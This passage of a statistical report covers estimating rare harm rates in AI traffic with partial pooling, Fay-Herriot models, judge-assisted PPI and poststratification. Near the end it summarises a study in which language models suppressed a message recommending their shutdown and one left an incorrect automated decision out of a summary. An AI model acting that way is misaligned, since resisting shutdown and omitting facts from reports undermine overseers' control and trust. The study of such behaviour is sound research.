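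A guarantee about total squared error is also an odd one for a safety team, because a method could lower the total while making the self-harm estimate much worse. In the eleven-category example, sexual content contributes 35% of the direct estimates' expected total squared error and self-harm about 1%. The theorem also doesn't apply to these counts, because counts of zero or one are far from normally distributed and the variances are very unequal. Efron and Morris chose players with the same number of at-bats partly to avoid unequal variances.

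When the variances differ but normality is a reasonable assumption, pooling can give each unit its own weight. Efron and Morris show this with the prevalence of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. In one city the prevalence was 29% above what its residents' ages predicted, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. In another it was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. Pooling reduced the first excess to 3.5% and the second only to 19%, which reversed their order. A developer who labels some categories on far more turns than others can expect similar reversals.

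### The exchangeability assumption

The two-layer models, unlike the James-Stein theorem, assume that the true rates come from a common distribution. The usual justification for this assumption is exchangeability.

1. Before seeing the counts, the team knows nothing that would make it expect a higher rate in one category than in another. If someone shuffled the category names, the team's expectations would stay the same.
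2. The team can therefore treat the true rates as draws from one distribution with an unknown centre and spread.
3. The counts in all categories carry information about that centre and spread.
4. So the counts in other categories should affect the estimate for this one, especially when its own count is small.

Exchangeable rates can differ widely. *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses* describes a method that Thall and colleagues published in 2003 for testing one treatment on several subtypes of a disease. They assume the effects are different but exchangeable, so good results in one subtype raise expectations for the others.

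The first premise is the most likely to fail. It is false for the eleven categories, because the developer already has the GPT-5.2 rates, in which sexual content is almost a hundred times as common as extremism. Pooling toward one mean ignores this information. If a model uses it through covariates, exchangeability has to hold only for the differences that the covariates don't explain.

The assumption may not hold for some categories even when past rates are unavailable. Suppose one harm has a dedicated safeguard, such as a filter that blocks nearly every such reply, and its true rate is 0.1 per 100,000. A sample of 50,000 turns will almost certainly contain no cases. The gamma-Poisson fit would give an estimated rate of 1.6 per 100,000 and the logistic-normal fit 4.2, which are 16 and 42 times the true rate. The team knew about the filter before drawing the sample, so it had no grounds for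 treating this category like the others. It could leave the category out of the pool or include the safeguard in the model.

When a harm comes mostly from one group of accounts, it can also distort the estimates for other categories. Suppose a propaganda campaign adds 40 extremism cases to the sample, raising the count from 4 to 44. The direct estimate for extremism is still valid for that fortnight, but after a refit, the estimate for mental health rises from 1.6 to 2.0 under the gamma-Poisson model and from 4.2 to 5.1 under the logistic-normal model. The campaign doesn't make the assistant more likely to reinforce a delusion, but the model has no term for campaigns, so the fit treats the burst as evidence about harm rates in general. A team that sees one account or one prompt behind many of a category's cases could fit the model with and without that category and compare the results.

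Pooling may be unsuitable for a very severe category even if exchangeability holds, because severity affects the consequences of a mistake more than it affects the rate. Squared error treats an estimate that is 5 per 100,000 too low as no worse than one that is 5 too high, but for help with mass violence the low estimate could delay a response. If such a category has an unusually high count, pooling will lower its estimate when the developer most needs to notice it. Publishing the direct estimate and its exact interval next to the pooled rate prevents the pooled figure from hiding a rise. It is also sensible to limit how far pooling may move the estimate, in the style of Efron and Morris.

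### Should unrelated harms inform one another?

Many people are suspicious of partial pooling. The number of replies with forbidden sexual content seems to have no bearing on how often a model helps extremists, so an estimate that mixes the two looks to them like a mistake, even if its average error is low.

The method estimates how much each category should borrow from the others. If the harms have little in common, their rates will usually be far apart, so the estimated spread will be large and the method will leave each category's own estimate almost unchanged, as happened with the weight of 0.94. If the eleven counts had varied no more than chance would explain, the fit would have pooled them completely, and a team with no other information would have had little reason to object.

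This is a good answer to the objection that pooling borrows recklessly across categories, but the analyst still has to make choices that the counts don't settle, such as which categories to pool. When the gamma-Poisson fit uses all eleven, the weight on each category's own data is 0.94 and the estimated rate for mental health is 1.6 per 100,000. Without sexual content and harassment, the weight falls to 0.83 and the estimate rises to 2.5. With only the seven rarest categories, the weight is 0.60 and the estimate is 3.6. Choosing this last pool after seeing the counts, because its categories resemble one another, would understate the real spread. A defensible grouping has to be based on something known in advance, such as a taxonomy or past rates.

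The fit also estimates a single degree of pooling for all the categories. Eleven counts aren't enough to show that violence and violent wrongdoing are more closely related to each other than to emotional reliance.

In a fully Bayesian analysis, the degree of pooling depends on the data and on what Stan's *Hierarchical Logistic Regression* calls "a prior on the amount of pooling", which the analyst must choose. This prior hardly matters when there are thousands of groups, but it can matter when there are only eleven. Carpenter's baseball tutorial uses a beta distribution for the players' chances of a hit, with a prior that favours small values of the concentration, which corresponds to $\beta$ here. That prior gives a probability of only about 6 in a million to values above the 2,990 fitted to the harm counts. The counts would outweigh most of the prior's effect, but someone who copied the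 code would get somewhat less pooling than the data support, because the default prior was written for events that happen a quarter of the time.

### A biology trial that pooled five tasks

AI safety researchers have used partial pooling when successes were similarly scarce. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Of these people, 77 chosen at random could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

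The planned main outcome was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with language models achieved it, as did five without. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit. For individual tasks, the ratio was 0.85 for cloning but above 1 for the others, at 1.05 for pipetting, 1.25 for cell culture, 1.54 for virus production and 1.58 for measuring RNA. None of these differences was statistically significant.

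Hong and colleagues then fitted four Bayesian models, which they had not planned in advance. Two estimated each task's difficulty and the benefit from language models independently of the other tasks. The other two were hierarchical and partially pooled the five tasks' values. One model of each kind included a term for each participant's skill. The researchers chose the hierarchical model with skill terms. It gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence (interval 0.69 to 2.35) and a 78% probability that language models helped. For a new task of the same type, it predicted a ratio of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

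The estimate moved from a 21% reduction in success to a 32% increase, and the interval became much narrower. Pooling across tasks probably explains only part of this change. The raw ratio is based on nine people who completed the whole sequence, while all four models use every success and failure in each task. Even with no pooling, multiplying the raw ratios for the three core tasks gives about 1.6, which is also an increase, although this calculation wrongly treats the tasks as independent.

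The researchers' cross-validation also suggests that pooling across tasks did little to improve prediction. Cross-validation scores how well a model predicts observations left out of the fit, and higher scores are better. With skill terms, the hierarchical model scored −309.0 and its independent counterpart −310.8, which is nearly the same. Without skill terms, the scores were −362.7 and −364.9. Accounting for differences between participants improved prediction far more than sharing information between tasks did. Hong and colleagues report that the pooled effect was broadly similar under all four models but that the estimates for individual tasks differed.

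Exchangeability matters most for those individual estimates. In participants' chat logs, the language models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong sequences and reagents for cloning. This is a specific reason to expect less benefit in cloning, and a pooled model without this information will tend to pull the cloning estimate toward those for the more favourable tasks. The average over tasks is less affected, but a developer has little use for an average across harm categories because it needs a rate for each one.

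### Sparse counts in drug safety

The closest mature precedent is the monitoring of medicines after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects and looks for drugs that appear with a particular side effect unusually often. A simple measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the share of a drug's reports that mention the side effect by the same share for all other drugs. The FDA notes that this ratio does not adjust for small counts. One report when 0.01 are expected by chance gives the same ratio, 100, as 100 reports when one is expected.

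William DuMouchel addressed this problem in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999). He worked with a table of drugs and side effects that had millions of cells, most with a count of 0 or 1. For drug $i$ and side effect $j$, he first calculated an expected count $E_{ij}$ on the assumption that the two were unrelated, then modelled the actual count as

$$N_{ij}\sim\text{Poisson}(E_{ij}\,\lambda_{ij}).$$

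The ratio $\lambda_{ij}$ is how many times more common the pair is than expected, and it comes from a prior fitted to the whole table. DuMouchel used a mixture of two gamma distributions, so that most pairs can have ordinary ratios and a minority high ones. A single gamma with $\alpha=\beta=1$ is enough to show the effect. For the pair with one report against an expected 0.01, the ratio drops from 100 to (1 + 1)/(0.01 + 1), or about 2. For the pair with 100 reports against an expected one, it drops only to about 50, so that pair still stands out in a ranking. The FDA's later method, the Multi-Item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, extends this idea.

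Nobody knows what share of side effects people report, just as nobody knows what share of harmful content users report. Investigators can therefore use a shrunken reporting ratio as a signal, but not as an estimate of a side effect's prevalence. But DuMouchel's table had enough cells to estimate the shape of the prior, including its upper tail, and eleven harm categories are too few for that.

DuMouchel also pooled ratios of observed to expected counts, whereas the fit to the eleven harms pooled raw rates. Headaches are far more common than liver failure, but the expected counts account for that difference before pooling, so the ratios are much more alike than the raw rates. For harm categories, the expected count could come from the previous model's rate. The GPT-5.4 rates for sexual content and self-harm differ by a factor of thirty, but relative to GPT-5.2, the rate for sexual content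 rose by a factor of 1.2 and the rate for self-harm fell by a factor of 1.4.

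## Using harm taxonomies, past rates and judge scores to guide the pooling

Pooling toward a common mean did little to improve the estimates for the eleven categories. A category's rate under the previous model is a much better guess at its current rate than that mean is. The root-mean-square difference between the GPT-5.4 rates and the average of all eleven is 31 per 100,000, but only 12 between the GPT-5.4 rates and the same categories' GPT-5.2 rates. Pulling each estimate toward a prediction specific to that category should therefore work better, provided that the prediction isn't badly out of date.

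### The Fay-Herriot model

The standard tool for this in small area estimation is a model that Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. In the notation of Kawano and colleagues, adapted to harm categories, it has two layers:

$$z_c\mid\theta_c\sim\text{Normal}(\theta_c,\,d_c),\qquad \theta_c=x_c^{\top}\beta+v_c,\qquad v_c\sim\text{Normal}(0,\sigma^2).$$

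Here $z_c$ is the direct estimate for category $c$, $\theta_c$ is the true rate, and $d_c$ is the sampling variance, which the analyst estimates beforehand and then treats as known. The covariates $x_c$ are facts about the category, such as its old rate. The coefficients $\beta$ turn them into a prediction, and $v_c$ is the category's departure from that prediction. For given $\beta$ and $\sigma^2$, the best estimate is

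$$\hat\theta_c=\gamma_c z_c+(1-\gamma_c)\,x_c^{\top}\beta,\qquad \gamma_c=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d_c}.$$

This is the earlier compromise with two changes. The estimate moves toward $x_c^{\top}\beta$ instead of a shared mean, and $\sigma^2$ measures only the differences between categories that the covariates don't explain. A good covariate makes $\sigma^2$ small, so the model pools the categories more strongly. In the eleven-category example, replacing the common mean with the old rates would lower the weight on a typical category's own data from 0.94 to about 0.70.

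As a category's sample grows, $d_c$ shrinks toward zero and the estimate converges on the direct one, so any error introduced by a bad covariate also shrinks toward zero. That error is largest where data are scarce, which is where a developer wants help from pooling.

### Zero cases and an estimated variance of zero

For a yes-or-no outcome, analysts usually estimate the sampling variance as $\hat d_c=z_c(1-z_c)/n$. This estimate is zero when a sample has no cases, so the normal interval, which uses the same formula, has zero width.

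The sample contained no mental health cases, so $z_c$ and $\hat d_c$ are both zero. The weight $\gamma_c$ is then 1, whatever the value of $\sigma^2$. As a result, neither the old rate of 3.5 per 100,000 nor the data from the other categories affects the estimate, and the model returns zero with no uncertainty for the category with the least evidence.

Small counts above zero cause a milder version of this problem. The true sampling variance for self-harm is 7.4 (in squared units of one per 100,000), but the estimate from its single case is 4. For extremism, the true variance is 9.2, but the estimate from four cases is 16. Because the estimated variance rises with the count, the model corrects rates that are too high by chance more than those that are too low. On average, this pushes the pooled rates down.

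Kawano and colleagues encountered the zero-variance problem in their benchmark study, which estimates a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task. When the sampled answers for a task type were all right or all wrong, they left that type out of the error measures for that sample. At their smallest sample size, this excluded an average of 0.6 task types per sample. It would happen much more often with harm rates, since about 91% of samples from a segment with 2,500 sampled turns would contain no self-harm. Leaving those samples out would also bias the results. Even with 50,000 turns, the direct estimates for self-harm average 4.4 per 100,000 across the samples that contain at least one case, compared with a true rate of 3.7.

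One remedy is to model the count itself with a binomial or Poisson likelihood, as the gamma-Poisson and logistic-normal models do. A zero count is then evidence for a low rate, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

Another remedy is to keep the Fay-Herriot model and smooth the variances by computing each $d_c$ from a predicted rate instead of the observed one. For mental health, the old rate of 3.5 per 100,000 implies a sampling variance of 7.0. If true rates typically differ from old rates by half the old rate, $\sigma^2$ for this category is 1.75², or about 3.1. The weight on the observed rate of zero is then 3.1/(3.1 + 7.0), or about 0.30, and the estimate is about 2.4 per 100,000.

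Moving to the log-odds scale doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the log-odds of an observed zero are undefined. Smoothed variances are more practical for estimates corrected by prediction-powered inference (PPI), because these estimates are no longer counts and a binomial likelihood can't be applied to them directly.

### The eleven categories with the old rates as predictions

The gamma-Poisson model needs only a small change to use the old rates. Let $m_c$ be the GPT-5.2 rate for category $c$, and let $E_c=n\,m_c$ be the number of cases the sample would contain on average if nothing had changed. Then

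$$r_c\sim\text{Gamma}\!\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\alpha}{m_c}\right),\qquad \hat r_c=m_c\,\frac{\alpha+K_c}{\alpha+E_c}.$$

The prior mean for each category is its old rate, and the shape $\alpha$ controls how far the new rate may plausibly move from it. The weight on the category's own data is $E_c/(E_c+\alpha)$.

A developer has to choose $\alpha$ before seeing the new counts, but can use past releases as a guide. Williams and colleagues give rates for nine of the eleven categories under both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Hate fell from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000, sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7, and violence barely changed. The squared logarithm of the ratio of new to old rates averages 0.245. For a gamma distribution, the variance of the logarithm is roughly $1/\alpha$, so $\alpha$ is about 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of half the old rate.

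All rates in the table are per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Cases | Cases expected at old rate | Weight on own data | Direct estimate | Pooled estimate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 49 | 44.4 | 0.92 | 98 | 97.2 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36 | 28.0 | 0.88 | 72 | 70.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17 | 9.0 | 0.69 | 34 | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 19 | 6.3 | 0.61 | 38 | 28.1 | 32.1 |
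| Violent wrongdoing | 5 | 12.5 | 0.76 | 10 | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 9 | 5.7 | 0.59 | 18 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| Sexual minors | 8 | 3.6 | 0.47 | 16 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 4 | 6.7 | 0.62 | 8 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| Mental health | 0 | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 8 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 2.6 | 0.39 | 2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The pooled estimate is closer to the truth in nine categories, all except sexual content and hate. Its total squared error is 354, compared with 403 for the direct estimates and 461 for gamma-Poisson pooling toward a common mean. Most of the improvement is in the seven rarest categories, where the total falls from 120 to 27. The better of the two common-mean models only reduces it to 91.

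One invented draw may be unrepresentative, so the average over many samples is a better test. With the true rates and the prior held fixed, the expected total squared error is 519 for the pooled estimates and 623 for the direct ones, a reduction of 17%. Pooling toward a common mean reduced the error by about 5%. For the seven rarest categories, the expected total drops by almost half, from 134 to 71. These averages describe only one change of model, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the old rates could be more or less useful for another.

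### When the old rate is out of date

Pooling raises the expected squared error for hate, emotional reliance and extremism, the three categories whose rates more than doubled. In the fictional sample, pooling improved the estimate for emotional reliance only because that category's count happened to be high.

Extremism is the most worrying case. Its pooled estimate of 1.6 per 100,000 is slightly closer to the truth than the direct estimate of 8, but it is too low, which is the more dangerous error. Over many samples the pooled estimate would average 1.3, so a developer who looked only at this figure would probably miss most of a fivefold increase. At the old rate, the sample was expected to contain only 0.45 cases, so the category's own data get a weight of 0.10. That weight reaches one half when the expected count equals $\alpha$, which takes about 4,500 turns for sexual content and about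 440,000 for extremism.

Under the prior, which already allows for ordinary changes between models, the chance of four or more extremism cases was about 0.3%, a sign that the prior and the data disagree. A developer can calculate this probability for every category before pooling, and should treat a very surprising count as a reason to label more turns or read the cases. Another sign of disagreement is that the pooled estimate is below the lower limit of the exact interval, 2.2 per 100,000.

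The choice of $\alpha=4$ was also somewhat optimistic. Williams and colleagues also report the changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, which were much larger. Hate and harassment more than doubled, "sexual minors" rose almost fourfold, and extremism rose about eighteenfold. Using both sets of changes gives a shape between 1 and 2. Part of the measured movement is sampling noise, since extremism under GPT-5.2 had only about two cases in 200,000 conversations. But noise can't explain the rise in hate.

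With $\alpha=1.5$, the extremism estimate is 2.5 and the mental health estimate is 1.6. The expected total squared error is 532, barely worse than the 519 for $\alpha=4$, and all eleven categories now have a lower expected error than their direct estimates. The looser prior seems clearly better for safety work, because it is only very slightly less accurate on the stable categories and is more accurate on the ones that change.

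A developer can also improve the prediction itself. Using the GPT-5.4 forecasts that Williams and colleagues made from past conversations as the prior means, again with $\alpha=4$, lowers the total squared error in the fictional sample from 354 to 287 and raises the extremism estimate to 2.2. The forecasts were more accurate than the old rates in 11 of the 20 tracked categories, but not on average, and the old rates take no extra work to produce.

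### Families of harms

A taxonomy can supply information that a category's own history lacks. If hate and harassment have both become more common since the last model, extremism may well have too, because similar training changes could affect all three. A model can represent this by giving each family of harms an effect of its own:

$$\log r_c=\log m_c+u_{f(c)}+v_c,\qquad u_f\sim\text{Normal}(0,\sigma_{\text{family}}^2),\qquad v_c\sim\text{Normal}(0,\sigma_{\text{category}}^2).$$

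The term $u_{f(c)}$ is the change shared by every category in category $c$'s family, $f(c)$, and $v_c$ is the change specific to category $c$. Kawano and colleagues use the same structure on the original scale, with one effect for each level of the taxonomy. The fit estimates a variance for each level. If families don't differ beyond what the covariates explain, the estimated family variance and the family effects will all be near zero.

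As a rough calculation for the example, suppose a developer puts hate, harassment and extremism in one family, and mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in another. The sample contains 53 cases of hate and harassment, 43% more than the 37 predicted from the old rates. Raising the prediction for extremism by the same proportion moves its pooled estimate (with $\alpha=4$) from 1.6 to 2.2 per 100,000. Emotional reliance and self-harm together have 20 cases, compared with about nine predicted from the old rates. Raising the prediction for mental health by that proportion moves its estimate from 2.4 to 4.0, much closer to the true rate of 5.2.

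But the same reasoning makes the self-harm estimate less accurate. The other two categories in its family have 19 cases against eight expected, which would raise the self-harm estimate from 3.9 to 6.0. The true rate is 3.7, and it had fallen. Nearly all of the apparent family increase comes from emotional reliance. A fitted model would apply only part of the shared change, but it would have to estimate that fraction from a handful of families.

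Eleven categories are too few to estimate how alike related harms are. Kawano and colleagues had 34 task types in five families and still used informative priors to stabilise the variances. A developer whose taxonomy has more than a hundred second-level labels could estimate this similarity much better, though each label would have even fewer cases.

### Judge scores as a correction and as a prediction

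When a judge has labelled all the traffic, tuned PPI can use its scores to make the direct estimate in the Fay-Herriot model more precise, which lowers $d_c$. The judge's average score in each category can also serve as a covariate in $x_c$, which improves the prediction. Kawano and colleagues call the combination prediction-powered smoothing. They compute a tuned PPI estimate for each group, using one tuning weight fitted on all groups together, and then fit a Bayesian Fay-Herriot model to these estimates.

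A judge that is bad at one of these jobs can still be good at the other. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 10 false positives per 100,000 turns adds little to the direct estimate for self-harm. But if it has the same error rates in every category, its flag rate per 100,000 turns in each is almost exactly 10 plus 0.9 times the true rate. All eleven categories then lie on a straight line, which a regression with enough trusted labels could fit and use to predict every rate well. The prediction fails if the false positive rate varies between categories by more than the rare harms' own rates, which could easily happen with real judges.

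Kawano and colleagues tested their method on two datasets in which every outcome is known, so they could compare each estimate with the true value. For the benchmark study, they used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of how thousands of language models answered the same questions. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on each of the 34 task types from a sample of 10% of the 9,324 questions, or about 27 per type. They repeated the sampling 100 times.

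In place of a judge they used one of three predictors:

- whether an earlier model specialised in mathematics had answered the question correctly
- whether a small general-purpose model had
- the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had, which they call historical difficulty

The correlations with phi-4's own results on individual questions were 0.31, 0.33 and 0.61. The table gives the root-mean-square error in estimated accuracy after each component was added, so 0.082 means 8.2 percentage points.

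| Method | Mathematics model | General model | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Pooled toward a common mean | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Same, starting from tuned PPI | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Pooled toward a prediction for each task type | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| With taxonomy effects added | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 |

Pooling alone cut the error by only 2%, or about 4% in squared error, close to the 5% in the eleven-category example. With historical difficulty, the full method cut the error by 27% to 0.059, slightly above the 0.056 that the direct estimate reached with twice as many labels.

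The two weak predictors were about equally accurate on single questions, but the general model's averages by task type were more useful. Adding them lowered the error from 0.080 to 0.071, while adding the mathematics model's averages lowered it only from 0.078 to 0.075. The mathematics model does well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so the errors in its averages follow the taxonomy. Taxonomy effects account for much of that pattern, and this predictor gained the most from them. A developer comparing two safety judges should therefore check how well each judge's flag rates track true rates across categories, as well as how often its individual labels are right.

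Tuning mattered too. Plain PPI raised the error to about 0.105 with either weak predictor.

The traffic study treated the PRISM ratings as the traffic of a single service that sends conversations to 21 language models. It estimated the average satisfaction rating, from 1 to 100, in each of 63 groups, one for each combination of model and conversation type. A 10% sample gave about 108 ratings per group. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano, predicted each user's rating. Scoring all the responses cost about six dollars. The judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with individual ratings and 0.93 with group averages, so it was far better at ranking groups than at ranking responses.

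The direct estimates had an error of 2.51 points. Tuned PPI with the judge reduced this to 2.42, smoothing to 2.25, and taxonomy effects further to 1.94. Smoothing with extra covariates gave the lowest error, 1.53. These covariates were the length of the response, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the user chose it over the alternatives. Adding taxonomy effects to this model raised the error to 1.72. The best structure therefore differs between datasets, and Kawano and colleagues propose a validation score for choosing it from the sample alone.

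The figure of 1.53 is probably too optimistic for ordinary deployments, because a record of which responses users chose contains much of the information in their ratings. Few assistants collect comparable data, and for harmful replies a user's approval could even be misleading.

Neither study concerns outcomes as rare as misuse, which is a more basic limit. With 27 questions per task type, phi-4 typically gets some right and some wrong, and each of 108 satisfaction ratings is informative. A group of 108 chatbot turns, however, would contain on average 0.004 cases of self-harm. Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing may be even more valuable for rare outcomes, because direct estimates are so imprecise there. That is plausible, but their model assumes that each direct estimate follows a bell curve with a known variance, and a count that is nearly always zero satisfies neither assumption.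 The results are good evidence for using informative covariates, but they provide little evidence on whether this particular model would work on harm rates.

### Earlier shrinkage work in AI evaluation

Researchers have only recently applied these methods to AI systems, mostly to measure accuracy. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, estimated performance for groups defined by several attributes at once, which quickly become small as attributes are added. They fit a regression with a lasso penalty, which sets a coefficient to zero unless the data justify a nonzero value. If each group has its own coefficient, a group's estimate departs from the shared prediction only when there is enough evidence of a difference.

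Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, instead used the Fay-Herriot weight to combine a direct estimate with a machine-learned prediction. The prediction can come from any regression method, and if it is linear, the result is the Fay-Herriot model. They tested four language models on question-answering datasets, each split into anywhere from 40 to more than 200 groups, and drew 1,000 samples from each dataset. The combined estimates had a squared error on average 30% lower than the direct estimates and 20% lower than the predictions alone. The lasso approach did about as well.

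On the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, a collection with mostly large groups, however, the average squared error rose from 0.0010 to 0.0016. The predictions for these tasks were very poor, with an error of 0.0195, and the weighting removed most, but not all, of the error they added.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest estimating each group's variance from its observed accuracy, so a group with zero successes gets a variance of zero in both methods. The lasso version weights each group by the inverse of its variance, so a group with no cases would get infinite weight. Applying either method to harm counts without smoothing the variances would cause the same problem as with mental health.

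*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) combines shrinkage with PPI. Its algorithm computes a tuned PPI estimate and its variance $\tilde\sigma_j^2$ for each problem, then gives the estimate the weight $\hat\omega/(\hat\omega+\tilde\sigma_j^2)$. The remaining weight goes to the predictor's own average for that problem. Because $\hat\omega$ is fitted across all problems, an accurate predictor gets more weight in every problem. Prediction-powered smoothing has much the same design but adds a regression and, optionally, a taxonomy.

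*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, models outcomes directly. It provides a framework and software for multilevel models in which questions belong to subdomains and subdomains to domains. The models use a binomial likelihood for right-or-wrong answers, so a group with no successes causes no special difficulty. They partially pool estimates across the levels, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. The framework is meant for large evaluations as well as those with fewer than 20 data points.

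Two later comparisons support this kind of model, with conditions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that when such a model was used to estimate the effect of extra reasoning, the estimates were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from resampling whole clusters. The US standards institute NIST found that multilevel models gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and measured uncertainty more efficiently, but only when the analyst had specified them well.

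But using the HiBayES software doesn't guarantee partial pooling. In April 2026 the institute published *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study of what leads language models to act against their users' or operators' wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommends shutting the model down. The researchers ran 23 models in 11 simulated environments and collected 628,653 samples. Even after they had adjusted the environments to provoke such behaviour, 74 of the 253 combinations of model and environment had no cases.

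The analysis that combined models and environments gave each combination its own baseline log-odds, with the same fixed, very wide prior centred on a rate of about 5%. The fit didn't estimate the prior's centre or width from the data, so a zero in one environment had no direct influence on the baseline in another. The baselines were therefore not pooled, but the effects of 12 features of the environment, such as a conflict between the model's goal and the company's, were completely pooled across combinations.

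That choice suits their question, which is how much each feature changes behaviour rather than how often the behaviour occurs. They describe a hierarchical alternative that lets each model's sensitivity to a feature vary between environments around a typical value, but they say it would need many more environments to give precise answers.

Pooling the baselines would have been risky as well. GPT-5 had no cases of misbehaviour in ten of the environments but misbehaved in 30% of samples in the eleventh, where it had to summarise a review and could leave out an incorrect automated decision. A statistical model fitted to the ten zeros would have predicted a very low rate for the eleventh.

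## Multilevel regression and poststratification: from sampled traffic to all traffic

Developers often need a harm rate for more traffic than they can review, and the reviewed part may have a different mix of products, languages and users. If a coding tool carries 30% of all turns but supplies only 5% of the labelled ones, the sample average gives the coding tool too little weight. Partial pooling alone makes the estimates for the sampled traffic more precise but doesn't correct the mix. Pollsters have the same problem when young men answer a survey more readily than older women, and one of their main remedies is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP).

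### The two steps

To poststratify, the analyst divides the population into cells, such as women aged 30 to 44 in Ohio with a college degree, averages the answers in each cell, and weights each average by the cell's share of the population. But with thousands of cells, most cells have only a handful of answers or none. *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) replaces the averages with predictions from a partially pooled model of a yes-or-no outcome. *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) applies the method to US pre-election polls from 1988 and 1992 and compares the state estimates with the actual results.

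Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, write the regression step as

$$\Pr(y_i=1)=\text{logit}^{-1}\Big(X_i\beta+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha^k_{j[i]}\Big),\qquad \alpha^k_j\sim\text{Normal}(0,\sigma_k^2).$$

The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ turns log-odds into a probability. The term $X_i\beta$ is an ordinary regression on known facts, such as how respondent $i$'s state voted in the last election. Each $\alpha^k$ is the effect of belonging to one group, such as an age band or a state. The model estimates a separate spread $\sigma_k$ for each variable, so it pulls the effects of sparsely sampled groups toward zero more strongly.

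The fitted model gives an estimate $\theta_j$ for every cell $j$, including cells where nobody answered. The poststratification step then averages these estimates over any part $S$ of the population, using the known cell sizes $N_j$:

$$\theta_S=\sum_{j\in S}w_j\,\theta_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{N_j}{N_S},$$

where $N_S$ is the total size of the cells in $S$.

### A version for harm rates

For AI traffic, a cell could be a combination of product $p$, language $l$ and region $g$. The rate of harm category $c$ in cell $j$ could then follow

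$$\log\frac{r_{cj}}{1-r_{cj}}=\mu+a_c+b_p+d_l+e_g+(ab)_{cp}+(ad)_{cl}+(ae)_{cg}+(bd)_{pl}.$$

Each family of terms has a normal distribution with mean zero and its own spread. The published rate for category $c$ is $\sum_j N_j r_{cj}/\sum_j N_j$, where the turn counts $N_j$ come from the developer's server logs. The previous model's rates can be used as covariates in place of some of the category effects.

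The terms in brackets are interactions, which let the effect of one variable depend on another. Without $(ab)_{cp}$, moving from the chat app to the coding tool would multiply the odds of every harm by the same factor. That is implausible, since people probably ask a coding tool for less sexual content and more help with breaking into computers.

Interactions need a lot of data. Five products, 20 languages and ten regions make 1,000 cells, and with eleven categories in each cell there are 11,000 rates to estimate. The running example has only 152 cases, so most estimated interactions would stay close to zero or follow whatever prior the analyst chose.

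Modelling all the categories together at least avoids the practical difficulty of building a separate model for each one. According to Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls*, Pew left MRP out of an earlier comparison of weighting methods mainly because it requires a separate model for every survey question.

### Four cells, one of them unsampled

Suppose a developer wants the rate of hate across two products and two languages. It has labelled 50,000 turns, but none from Spanish-language API traffic. For simplicity, the model has a baseline for English chat, one effect for the API and one for Spanish. Each effect has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. The table shows the most probable values after fitting, with all rates per 100,000 turns.

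| Cell | Share of traffic | Labelled turns | Cases | Direct estimate | Model estimate | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app, English | 50% | 40,000 | 12 | 30 | 35.0 | 17.5 |
| Chat app, Spanish | 20% | 6,000 | 6 | 100 | 61.9 | 12.4 |
| API, English | 20% | 4,000 | 1 | 25 | 32.5 | 6.5 |
| API, Spanish | 10% | 0 | none | none | 57.5 | 5.7 |

The adjusted rate is 42.1 per 100,000, compared with 38 in the raw sample. It is higher mainly because Spanish chat has a high rate and makes up 20% of traffic but only 12% of the sample.

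The three sampled cells contribute 36.4 of the 42.1. That part is based on 19 real cases, although pooling has changed the cell estimates considerably. The other 5.7 is extrapolated for Spanish API traffic, which was not sampled. The model multiplies the English chat rate by 1.77 for Spanish and by 0.93 for the API, which gives a rate of 57.5. This assumes that Spanish has the same proportional effect in the API as in the chat app, and no label in the sample can test that assumption.

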